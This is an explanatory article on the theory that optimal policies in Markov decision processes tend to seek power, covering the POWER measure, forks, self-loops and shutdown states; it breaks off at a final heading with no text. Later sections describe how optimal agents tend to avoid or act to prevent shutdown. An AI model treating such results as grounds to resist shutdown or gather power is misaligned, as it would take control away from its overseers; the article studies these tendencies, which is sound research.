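# Which features of an environment make optimal policies look power-seeking: reachable options, self-loops and distant rewards in Markov decision processes

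## Markov decision processes, self-loops and a measure of power

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. MDPs are the usual setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

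AI safety researchers also use Markov decision processes to work out what behaviour would be best for most possible reward functions. They keep the states and actions but leave the reward function unspecified. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built the first formal theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in many environments, the best behaviour for most reward functions includes staying switched on and keeping a range of choices open. Whether this tendency appears depends on how many end points the agent can still reach after an action, where it can stay put, and how far away the best rewards are.

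### A robot with four states

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this as a requirement on the states, each of which must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

An MDP is deterministic if each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. It can then be drawn with a dot for each state and an arrow for each action. For example, a robot might have four states: Start, Hall, Lab and Off. From Start it can go to Hall or Off. From Hall it can go to Lab or stay. From Lab it can only go back to Hall, and from Off it can only stay in Off.

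A policy is a rule that gives one action for each state. The robot has a real choice only at Start and at Hall, with two arrows each, so there are four policies in all. (The textbook definition also lets a policy choose at random, with fixed probabilities. Turner and colleagues mostly work with policies that don't.)

The arrow from Hall back to Hall is a self-loop, which Turner and colleagues call a 1-cycle. It is an action that leaves the agent in its current state, so the agent can stay there indefinitely. Off also has a self-loop, which is the only option there. A state in which every action is a self-loop is a terminal state, and modellers often use one to represent shutdown or death.

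Conventions differ on the reward a terminal state gives. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an episode ends in an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state keeps giving its own reward, like any other state. If Off always gave zero and the other states always gave something positive, avoiding Off would be optimal by construction and there would be nothing to prove. When Off has its own reward, that reward may be the largest in the graph, and switching off is then the robot's best option.

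In this example, the robot gets a reward of 0.3 for each step it spends in Hall, 0.9 in Lab, 0.5 in Off and 0 in Start. To compare policies that run forever, we also need a discount rate γ, which is a number from 0 to 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. A reward of 1 on every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. An optimal policy gets the highest possible discounted reward for the given reward function.

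At γ = 0.9, going to Off is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, counting from arrival. Going to Hall and then shuttling between Hall and Lab is worth about 5.84, so the optimal policy goes to Hall. Lowering γ to 0.2 makes future rewards count for less, without changing the graph or the rewards themselves. Off is then worth 0.625 and Hall 0.5, so the optimal policy switches the robot off. The optimal choice changes at exactly γ = 0.5.

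At γ = 0 the agent is myopic. It takes the action with the best immediate reward, so here it chooses Off (0.5) over Hall (0.3). Turner and colleagues start their sum with the state the agent already occupies, so at exactly zero no other state would count and all policies would tie. They therefore define the myopic case as the limit as γ shrinks towards 0. They also treat γ = 1 as a limit, because the undiscounted sum can grow without bound. In that limit, the average reward per step dominates.

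### From instrumental convergence to a question one can calculate

Informal arguments that AI systems would seek power came before the mathematical ones. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts the tendency. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to the example of a chess-playing machine, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off.

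Other researchers have replied that such worries come from projecting human motives onto machines. To make the dispute more precise, Turner and colleagues asked a narrower question: which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given MDP? Optimal policies stand in for "highly intelligent agents", and the question doesn't require attributing motives to them.

The new question is stricter than Bostrom's thesis in one respect, because an optimal action has to be the best one available. An aim is convergent in Bostrom's sense if it improves the odds of achieving many goals. For example, a large salary might help a person with nearly every goal, even if looking for one isn't the best thing for them to do. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the hypothesis in the stronger form, that most objectives are best served by gaining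 power and resources.

"Most" also needs a definition, since there are infinitely many reward functions. One way to define it is to pick a probability distribution over them and find the probability that a given action is optimal. A common choice is IID reward, where each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, such as a uniform one between 0 and 1.

The four-state robot example is small enough to work out by hand. With γ close to 1, a robot that goes to Off collects Off's reward on every step. A robot that goes to Hall can at best collect Hall's reward on half the steps and the larger of Hall's and Lab's on the other half. A uniform draw between 0 and 1 averages 1/2 and the larger of two averages 2/3, so the Hall branch averages 7/12 per step. The chance that a uniform draw falls below a given value between 0 and 1 equals that value, so Hall beats Off for 7/12 of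 reward functions, or about 58%. For a myopic agent, Hall beats Off for 50% of reward functions, because the agent only compares one random reward with another.

The answer depends on the distribution of rewards. For example, if all the reward is always on Off, going to Off is always optimal. Turner and colleagues' theorems avoid much of this dependence by counting over all the ways of reshuffling one set of rewards among the states.

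### The POWER formula

That gives a meaning to "optimal for most reward functions" but not yet to "power". Here Turner and colleagues borrow from philosophy the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money counts as power on this view because it helps with so many different things, and somebody in restraints has little power because most goals have become harder to reach. Their measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, is

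POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is its own reward, V\*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from the chosen distribution.

Averaging over reward functions makes this a measure of general ability, because V\* for one reward function measures only how well the agent can do at one goal. If a state is excellent for collecting soda cans but useless for everything else, averaging over many goals lowers its score.

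The measure subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and collects that reward whatever it does next. With IID rewards, this lowers every state's average value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking of states. The subtraction matters for other distributions. If Start always carried a huge reward, the average value of being at Start would also be huge, even though the robot can never return there and has gained no influence over anything.

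The factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the weights on all future steps, excluding the present one, so that they add up to 1. Without it, they would add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER is thus a weighted average of reward per step, and it lies between 0 and 1 when rewards do.

Off is the easiest case. The robot gets Off's reward for ever, a uniform draw averages 1/2, and so Off has a POWER of 1/2 at every discount rate. That is what having no choices is worth. For a state with Hall's two arrows, Turner and colleagues derive (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). The 2/3 comes from choosing the better of two rewards on the next step, and the γ/2 is there because Lab leads only back to Hall, so if Lab has the better reward the robot can collect it only every other step. Give Lab a self-loop of its own and Hall's POWER becomes 2/3 at every discount rate. Working through the formula for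 all four states, with uniform IID reward, gives these values:

| State | Arrows lead to | POWER, γ near 0 | POWER, γ = 0.5 | POWER, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Hall, Off | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Hall | Hall, Lab | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Lab | Hall | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Off | Off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference in POWER between Hall and Lab shrinks toward zero as γ rises, because a far-sighted agent loses almost nothing by being one reversible step away from where it would like to be. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards.

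Empowerment, one of the earlier measures of power, comes from information theory. In a deterministic world, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. The choice of n matters: Turner and colleagues show a graph in which the answer flips depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses the discount rate instead of n, but it also requires an arbitrary choice of distribution over rewards.

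A bigger worry, I think for most readers, would be that V\* assumes perfect play.

Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. Their appendix therefore offers a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. In their example, an agent can reach five terminal states, but two of them each require finding a single action among an astronomical number of others. If the agent knows nothing, its power is the average of one random reward. Once it has found the three easy terminal states, its power is the expected best of three rewards, and it rises to the expected best of five only when the agent knows the whole graph.

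### Power-seeking actions

An action seeks power, relative to an alternative, when it leads to states with higher expected POWER than the alternative does. (The formal definition also counts ties.) At Start, going to Hall seeks power relative to going to Off at every discount rate in the table. The robot must choose a move, and either one removes some of its options. When γ is 0.5 or above, both moves therefore lead to a state with less POWER than Start, which is why the definition has to compare the moves with each other.

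Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition. With γ near 0, Hall has more POWER than Off, 0.67 against 0.50, yet going there is optimal for only half of reward functions. Optimality and POWER can also favor different actions when the agent is far-sighted. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The action with the higher POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. It keeps one extra end point within reach but takes longer to get to the end points that both actions can reach, so it is optimal only when the extra one is best. Any link between seeking POWER and being optimal therefore has to come from the structure of the particular environment.

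### Loops in the graph and loops in the behaviour

Hall's self-loop is part of the environment, but whether the robot uses it depends on the policy. With the rewards from earlier (0.3 in Hall, 0.9 in Lab), the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 passes through Hall on every second step and never takes the loop. If those two rewards are swapped on the same graph, the optimal policy goes to Hall and stays there for good.

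Confusing entering a 1-cycle with staying in it leads to misreadings of the theorems. Turner and colleagues prove that agents maximising average reward tend not to stay for ever in any given 1-cycle, but they warn that such agents may still enter one. In their example, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room will probably not end up idling on that particular spot, but it may cross the spot many times. Entering and staying are equivalent only at a terminal state, which the agent cannot leave.

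POWER also differs from power over people. The formula includes only one agent, and any people in the environment are part of the transition probabilities. A state can have high POWER because the agent has pushed somebody aside, or just because a lab is unlocked. Keeping options open can even lead to considerate behaviour. In a room with a vase, Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to tend not to break the vase straight away, because breaking it would remove options. They conjecture that for γ near 1 optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they have not proved it. They write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

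## A fork with more exits on one side

The simplest environment in which power and optimality go together is a fork with more exits on one side than the other. An exit is a state that the agent never leaves once it enters. The agent begins at Start and can take the left corridor to exit A or the right corridor to a choice between exits B and C. Every exit is two steps from Start.

Suppose for now that only the exits give reward. The delay is the same for all three, so discounting shrinks their rewards by the same factor and can't change which one is best. At any discount rate between 0 and 1, the optimal policy heads for the exit with the largest reward. There are six ways to distribute rewards of 10, 5 and 0 among the exits:

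| Exit A (left) | Exit B (right) | Exit C (right) | Optimal move at Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is optimal in four cases and going left in two. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) lists the same six permutations for a scene from the video game Pac-Man, in which going left means running into a ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Only the order of the rewards matters. Rewards of 10, 9.9 and 9.8 give the same split, because going left is optimal only when the largest reward is on A.

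When the fork has one exit on the left and k on the right, and rewards are drawn IID from any continuous distribution, ties have zero probability and each exit is equally likely to have the largest reward. Going right is therefore optimal with probability k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for k = 2, 10/11 for k = 10 and 1000/1001 for k = 1000.

With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the right corridor's POWER is also k/(k + 1), the average value of the largest of k draws. Its match with the probability that going right is optimal is a coincidence. If each reward is instead the square of a uniform draw, the right corridor's POWER with two exits drops from 2/3 to 1/2, while the probability stays at 2/3.

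The probability that going right is optimal changes a little if the corridors give random rewards too. For a myopic agent, which then compares only the two corridors, it is 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the corridors matter less and the probability rises to 2/3. At γ = 0.5, with uniform rewards, it is 37/60, or about 62%.

### Options as lists of visits

To turn this example into a theorem, Turner and colleagues need a definition of an option that works in any MDP. They use a policy's visit distribution, which lists the discounted time the agent spends in each state when it follows that policy from a given starting state. A visit after t steps counts as γ^t of a visit, and if transitions are random, each possible visit is also weighted by its probability.

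In the fork, the policy of going left has a visit distribution of 1 at Start, γ in the left corridor, γ²/(1 − γ) at exit A and 0 everywhere else. At γ = 0.9 those numbers are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, which add up to 10. The total is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy.

A policy's return is the sum over all states of its visits to each state times that state's reward. If A has a reward of 10 and every other state has a reward of 0, going left has a return of 81. Nothing else about a policy affects its return, so we can treat the available visit distributions as the agent's options. There are often fewer visit distributions than policies. The fork has four policies, since each policy specifies left or right at Start and B or C in the right corridor. It has only three visit distributions from Start, because an agent that goes left never chooses between B and C.

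Some options are never the single best choice. Suppose an agent in B could go back and forth between B and C. Its visits to each state would be a weighted average of those from staying in B and those from moving to C and staying there, so alternating can't earn more than the better of those two options. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated. An option is non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount rate between 0 and 1, it earns strictly more than every other option.

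### Copying the left side into the right

The proof requires the options on the right to include a copy of every option on the left, so having more options on the right isn't enough. To check for these copies, one swaps the labels of some states in pairs and leaves the other labels alone. This relabelling is called an involution, meaning that doing it twice restores the original labels.

In the fork, the relabelling swaps the left corridor with the right corridor and exit A with exit B. Start and exit C keep their labels. The option of going left has visits of 1 at Start, γ in the left corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) at A. The swap turns this into the option of going right and entering B, which has visits of 1 at Start, γ in the right corridor and γ²/(1 − γ) at B. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side, plus exit C.

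The same swap can be applied to rewards. Call a reward function R and its swapped version φR. Write Left(R) for the most the agent can earn by going left under R, and Right(R) for the most it can earn by going right. The argument then has three steps:

1. Every option on the left has a twin on the right, and the swap moves the rewards to the twin's states. So the agent can earn at least as much on the right under φR as it could on the left under R, or Left(R) ≤ Right(φR).
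2. Swapping φR gives R back, so the same reasoning starting from φR yields Left(φR) ≤ Right(R).
3. Now suppose going left is strictly better under R. Then Left(φR) ≤ Right(R) < Left(R) ≤ Right(φR), which means that going right is strictly better under φR.

For example, suppose R assigns 10 to A, 5 to B and 0 to C. Without the common discount factor, Left(R) is 10 and Right(R) is 5. The swap assigns 5 to A and 10 to B, so Left(φR) is 5 and Right(φR) is 10. The chain in the third step is then 5 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

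The swap thus turns every reward function that favors left into one that favors right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so among all the reward functions made by reshuffling the same rewards, at least as many favor right as favor left.

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because no single relabelling turns every reward function that favors right into one that favors left. For example, if the largest reward is on C, swapping A with B leaves it on C, and going right is still optimal.

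### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that one can get from it by changing which states have which rewards. The table of six cases reshuffled rewards among the exits only. A full orbit also includes the cases in which a corridor or Start gets one of the rewards. The fork has six states, so if one state has a reward of 10, another has 5 and the remaining four have 0, the orbit contains 30 reward functions. Working through all 30 gives these counts:

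| Discounting | Right optimal | Left optimal | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ near 0 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| γ = 0.5 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| γ near 1 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Only the long-run average counts | 16 | 8 | 6 |

Turner and colleagues compare this kind of count to a vote. Each reward function in the orbit counts as a vote for right if going right is strictly better, for left if going left is strictly better, and for neither if they tie. They say that right is at least as good as left for "most" reward functions if right gets at least as many votes as left in every orbit. This is stricter than requiring a majority over all reward functions together, because a large majority for right in one orbit can't make up for a loss in another.

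It is also weaker than "most" might suggest, because an even split satisfies it. Turner and Tadepalli later derived a ratio. Suppose n permutations each turn every reward function that favors left into one that favors right, and together they never produce the same reward function twice. Then every orbit contains at least n reward functions favoring right for each one favoring left.

Suppose only the exits matter and A has the largest reward. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best exit, and swapping those of A and C makes C the best. The two swaps always produce different reward functions, so reward functions for which going right is optimal outnumber those for which going left is optimal by at least two to one. With k exits on the right, there are k such swaps, and the ratio is at least k to one.

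The proviso about duplicates explains why the first three rows of the table have ratios below two to one. Suppose the left corridor has the 10 and Start has the 5. To favor right, a permutation has to swap the corridors as well as the exits. All three exits have a reward of 0, so swapping A with B produces the same reward function as swapping A with C, and that function counts only once. In the last row the corridors have no influence, and the ratio is exactly two to one.

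None of this requires IID reward. Turner and colleagues apply the same count to probability distributions over reward functions, which can represent beliefs about what an agent will optimize. For example, someone might be 90% sure that A has the largest reward. That belief favors left, but reshuffling the states gives an equally confident belief about B, which favors right. A reward function known for certain is the extreme case, with all the probability on one function.

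IID reward is then a special case. Relabelling the states leaves an IID reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. Going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left for at least half of the distributions in any orbit, so this must be true of the IID distribution.

### The two propositions and their conditions

Turner and colleagues turn this argument into one result about states and another about actions. The result about states, Proposition 6.6, applies when the options available from state s contain a copy of all the non-dominated options available from state s′. In that case, s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statement is false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so the two states aren't tied.

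In the fork, the right corridor can be s and the left corridor s′. With uniform IID reward, POWER is 2/3 for the right corridor and 1/2 for the left.

The proposition also covers the two versions of Hall from the four-state robot example. In the original version, the robot can stay in Hall or shuttle between Hall and Lab. If Lab has a self-loop, the robot can still do both, and can also move to Lab and stay there. Hall therefore has at least as much POWER in the self-loop version as in the original for most reward distributions, not only the uniform one.

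Because the proposition requires a copy, it can't compare states by their number of exits alone. For example, it doesn't apply if one state is one step from its only exit and another is two steps from each of ten exits, because no relabelling turns a one-step path into a two-step path. Only non-dominated options from s′ need a copy, since the others never raise the best attainable value. Requiring bounded rewards excludes distributions so spread out that the average in the POWER formula might not exist.

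The proposition compares two states at a time. If most reward functions give state 1 less POWER than state 2, and most give state 2 less than state 3, most don't necessarily agree with the whole ranking. Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities may contain different members of the orbit.

Proposition 6.9 is about two actions in the same state. Suppose that the options that begin with going right contain a copy of the options that begin with going left. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

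- Going right leads to at least as much expected POWER as going left, for most bounded distributions, if the agent can never return to Start after going left.
- Going right is at least as likely to be optimal as going left, for most distributions, if going left or right is the only way from Start to the states that lie beyond those two actions. (Another action with exactly the same effects is allowed.)

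Both statements hold at every discount rate γ from 0 to 1. As before, if the right side has an extra option that is non-dominated among all the agent's options from Start, the reverse statements are false for γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The ban on returning to Start is there because the options that begin with going left include only policies that go left every time the agent is at Start. If the left corridor had a door back to Start, the agent could enter the corridor, come back and then go right. POWER would include that possibility, but the set of copied options wouldn't.

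The condition about other routes rules out shortcuts. Suppose the agent had two more actions at Start, one leading straight to B and one straight to C. The right side would still contain a copy of the left side, but going through the right corridor would take longer than a shortcut, so it would be worthwhile only when the corridor itself had a reward. In the orbit of 30 reward functions at γ = 0.9, a shortcut is optimal for 14, going left for 11 and going right for only 5, even though going right still leads to more exits than going left.

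The original fork has no way back to Start and no shortcuts, so going right seeks POWER relative to going left and tends to be optimal.

### One extra step

These propositions require the two sides to match exactly, so they can stop applying after a small change to the environment. Suppose the left corridor is one step longer. Going left now gives visits of 1 at Start, γ and γ² in the two parts of the corridor, and γ³/(1 − γ) at A. Going right and entering B gives visits of 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ). The first list has four entries and the second has three. Relabelling states can't change the number of entries or their sizes, so the right side no longer contains a copy of the left for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

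If only the exits have rewards and none is negative, the case for going right seems stronger here than before, because the right side has more exits and they are closer. The propositions don't apply, but their conditions are sufficient for a tendency, not necessary, so the tendency may still exist.

An extra step on the right is a bigger problem because it can change which direction is optimal in most cases. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 on the exits, going right is still optimal in four of the six cases when γ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, getting 5 sooner is better than waiting an extra step for 10, so going left is optimal in four cases instead. The difference in distance stops mattering only in the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues treat that limit separately, using the cycles an agent can settle into.

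Chance events can also break the exact match between visit distributions that the proposition requires. If the door out of the left corridor jams one time in a hundred, the agent spends slightly more time in that corridor than it would in the right one. With uniform IID reward and γ = 0.5, going right would still have about a 62% chance of being optimal, but the proposition would no longer guarantee anything about every orbit.

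Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries these propositions need as "hard-to-satisfy", and they leave environments that are almost symmetrical to future work.

### A vase that can be broken only once

Any irreversible action creates a fork, since the agent can either take it or keep the choice for later. For example, a robot in a room with a vase can break the vase or leave it intact for now. Turner and colleagues write only that Proposition 6.9 "suggests" that the robot's optimal policies tend to spare the vase at first.

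For the proposition to apply exactly, the example needs a few more details. Suppose the vase stands on a table just inside the door, and the robot can either knock it over as it enters or leave it alone. Both moves take one step and put the robot in the same place. The door closes behind it, so it can't go back. Each state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole, so each position in the room appears in two states.

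A robot that has broken the vase can go anywhere in the room, but only with a broken vase. A robot that has left the vase alone can follow all the same paths with the vase intact. Swapping each "broken" state with its "intact" counterpart therefore maps every option that begins with breaking the vase to one that begins with leaving it alone. The robot that left the vase alone has extra options because it can still break the vase later. Leaving the vase alone therefore seeks POWER relative to breaking it, and is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions.

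This claim is only about the first move. Suppose the robot can settle by the window or at the desk, with the vase whole or broken. Each of these four outcomes has a different reward, and only the long-run average reward matters. In 12 of the 24 permutations of these rewards, the best outcome has a whole vase, so leaving it alone is strictly better. In the other 12, the best outcome has a broken vase, and the two first moves tie because the robot can break the vase now or later. Breaking it immediately is therefore never strictly better, but half of the reward functions still lead to a broken vase.

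The result also depends on the vase not being in the way. If the vase stands on the shortest path and walking around it takes an extra step, the two sides no longer match. A robot rewarded only for reaching the window will then knock the vase over at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because going around delays the reward and breaking the vase carries no penalty. Reaching the window is a much more ordinary goal than most of the permutations in the orbit, many of which give unrelated rewards to neighbouring positions in the room.

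### Permutations and the rewards that designers choose

The counts so far give every permutation equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely to come up in practice than others. In their discussion, they add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They think it may still be difficult to find members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the propositions don't show how difficult.

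Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this feature of the theorems "designer neutrality" and considers it a serious weakness. People want to know what AI systems will do given the choices their designers make. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Thorstad accepts that choosing the right reward function could be hard, but says this needs a separate argument.

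In the fork, the objection seems right to me. A designer who wants the agent to end up in A can put the largest reward there, and the agent will go left. The four permutations that favor right matter only if something makes them likely, such as mistakes in specifying rewards that resemble random reshuffling. For instance, a designer who mixed up the labels of the three exits at random would send the agent right two times out of three. Whether real mistakes look like this is an empirical question.

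The way designers write reward functions can also rule out most of an orbit. Suppose exit A is red, B and C are both blue, and the designer can only assign rewards by colour. A reward of 10 for red and 5 for blue makes left optimal. Swapping the rewards of A and B would give B and C different rewards, which the designer cannot express. Turner and Tadepalli allow for such restrictions by requiring every permuted reward function in their count to be one of those under consideration, a condition that fails here. The designer can write down only the original member of the orbit, so the count includes one reward function that makes left optimal and none that makes right optimal.

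## Being able to stay: self-loops, terminal states and shutdown

The agent in the fork could stay in any exit forever, so it could collect the best available reward on every later step. The four-state robot can't stay in Lab because Lab has no self-loop.

### What one self-loop is worth

With uniform IID reward, the formula that Turner and colleagues derive for Hall gives a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Giving Lab a self-loop would raise this to 2/3, an increase of about 0.08. In general, the increase is γ/(6(1 + γ)), which approaches 1/12 as γ approaches 1. When γ is near 0, a robot in Hall gains almost nothing, because only the next step's reward matters and the robot can already spend that step in Lab. A robot already in Lab gains slightly more, 1/(6(1 + γ)), because it can use the new loop one step sooner.

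If Hall loses its self-loop too, the robot has to alternate between two states for ever. It has no choices, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as in Off, where it visits only one state. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is at its minimum, which is the average reward, exactly when a state offers only one visit distribution.

Self-loops also affect how often it is optimal for the robot to switch itself off. Suppose Hall, Lab and Off have rewards of 10, 9 and 0 in some order, and only the long-run average matters. Working through the six permutations for each version of the graph gives the last column of this table:

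| Self-loops, apart from Off's | Hall's POWER, γ = 0.9 | Hall's POWER, γ near 1 | Permutations in which Off is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Hall | 0.59 | 0.58 | 3 of 6 |
| Hall and Lab | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 of 6 |

Suppose Hall gives a reward of 10, Lab gives 0 and Off gives 9. If only Off has a self-loop, Off is optimal even though its reward is second-best, because staying there gives 9 on every step, while alternating between Hall and Lab averages 5. If Hall also has a self-loop, the robot can stay in Hall and collect 10 on every step.

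The effect of self-loops depends on the rewards. When the rewards are 10, 1 and 0, Off is optimal in two of the six cases, whichever loops exist. When rewards are uniform and IID, the share of reward functions for which Off is optimal falls from 1/2 to 5/12 when Hall gets a loop, and to 1/3 when Lab gets one too.

All three versions have the same states, and the robot can reach the same ones from Start. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of graphs to criticise measures of power based on which states an agent can reach. In one graph the agent can spend only one step in a certain state, and in the other it can pick the better of two states and stay there. These measures don't distinguish between the two graphs.

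### Where the agent spends its time in the long run

An agent may also settle into a longer loop, or into a pattern that depends partly on chance. Turner and colleagues cover all of these cases with recurrent state distributions, or RSDs. An RSD lists the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1, and the RSD is the limit of the result as γ approaches 1.

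When the agent goes left in the fork, the entries for Start and the left corridor shrink to 0 and the entry for exit A approaches 1, so the RSD assigns all the agent's time to A. Adding a step to the left corridor doesn't change the RSD, although the same step broke the match between visit distributions.

With its original self-loops, the robot has three RSDs from Start. It can spend all its time in Off, spend all its time in Hall, or split its time equally between Hall and Lab. A policy is average-optimal if its RSD gives the highest average reward from every state. With uniform IID reward, ending up in Off is optimal for 5/12 of reward functions, staying in Hall for 4/12, and alternating between Hall and Lab for 3/12.

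Alternating comes last because an average of two random rewards is less likely to be extreme than a single reward. The effect is stronger for longer loops. The average reward around a loop of a hundred states is close to 1/2 for nearly every reward function, so such a loop will rarely beat the best of several states in which the agent can stay.

### Comparing sets of long-run outcomes

Theorem 6.13 in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* applies a version of the fork argument to RSDs. It compares a smaller and a larger set of RSDs available from the same state. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, under the pairwise relabelling used for the fork, and no RSD in either set may share a state with a non-dominated RSD outside both sets. When these conditions hold, then for most reward functions ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending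 up in the smaller one.

The robot shows why the second condition is necessary. Swapping the labels of Off and Hall turns "all the time in Off" into "all the time in Hall", but these outcomes aren't optimal equally often, because the swap also affects alternating between Hall and Lab, which is in neither set. Suppose Off has a reward of 5, Hall 0 and Lab 9. Staying in Off is optimal, because alternating averages only 4.5. If Off and Hall swap rewards, staying in Hall gives 5, but alternating now averages 7. Because of cases like this, staying in Off is optimal for 5/12 of reward functions and staying in Hall for only 4/12.

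If the larger set includes both of Hall's outcomes, the comparison covers every RSD, and the theorem guarantees that Hall is at least as likely to be optimal as Off. The actual probabilities are 7/12 for Hall and 5/12 for Off.

Because RSDs don't depend on the route, Theorem 6.13 applies in more environments than the earlier proposition about actions, including ones with corridors of unequal length. But it covers only agents that maximise average reward. In the abstract of the published paper, Turner and colleagues accordingly limit their claim about larger sets of terminal states to "maximizing average reward". For continuous IID rewards, a tendency that is strict in the limit as γ approaches 1 also holds for discount rates close enough to 1, but how close depends on the environment.

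### Shutdown as a single terminal state

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single 1-cycle when the agent can reach at least one other. The smaller set contains only the given 1-cycle, and the larger set contains every other RSD. The other 1-cycle serves as the copy in the larger set, and the two sets together include every RSD. For most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as staying in the given 1-cycle for good. If the agent can reach a third 1-cycle, ending up somewhere else is strictly more likely to be optimal for every continuous IID reward distribution.

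The corollary requires a second 1-cycle, which explains part of the table above. When neither Hall nor Lab has a self-loop, Off is the only 1-cycle, so the corollary doesn't apply, and Off is optimal in four of the six cases. With a self-loop at Hall, the corollary applies, so Off can't be strictly better in more than half of the cases, and the count drops to three.

The corollary is about staying in a 1-cycle. Entering a 1-cycle guarantees staying there only if the state is terminal, as the shutdown state is. An average-optimal policy that ends up somewhere else must therefore never enter the shutdown state, so this result about long-run behaviour also applies to avoiding shutdown.

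Turner and colleagues apply it to a position in Pac-Man in which going left means running into a ghost. They keep the game's transition rules but leave out its usual score. Going left leads only to a terminal "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of RSDs within reach, including many 1-cycles. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to go left, even though most reward functions don't resemble Pac-Man's score.

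This claim covers only immediate death. An agent may avoid this ghost and still end up in a different terminal state later. Tic-tac-toe makes the distinction clearer because every game has to end. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a blog post on the theory, Turner describes most far-sighted agents as postponing the end of the game. Postponing it leaves them more final boards to choose from.

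In an earlier version of their paper, Turner and colleagues give an example based on a small navigation task from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The agent can reach eleven states, each with a self-loop, and one of them represents shutdown. When γ is near 1, the agent's best plan is to go to the state with the largest reward and stay there. If rewards are drawn IID from a continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the largest reward, so optimal policies avoid shutdown for 10/11 of reward functions.

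They then suppose that the agent will be shut down unless it acts to prevent it. In the limit as γ approaches 1, preventing shutdown is still optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, however complicated the preventive steps are, because any finite delay becomes negligible. This assumes that the agent can prevent shutdown, which it can't if every action leads to Off when an operator presses a button.

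The fraction of a reward function's permutations for which survival is optimal can be much closer to 1 when survival leaves many more outcomes open. Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* considers an agent with two possible terminal states if it dies and 51 if it lives. The 51 contain 25 non-overlapping copies of the pair, so surviving is optimal for at least 25/26 of the permutations of any reward function. Turner conjectured that the bound could be improved slightly, to 51/53.

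The post also explains how a result about final outcomes can apply to more than one decision. Suppose that for 99.99% of permutations, every death state is strictly worse than some way of surviving. For those reward functions, avoiding death is optimal in any situation where the agent can still reach the better outcome. This doesn't mean that every optimal move seeks POWER, since an agent can stay alive while giving up most of its other options.

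### From the corollary to real shutdown buttons

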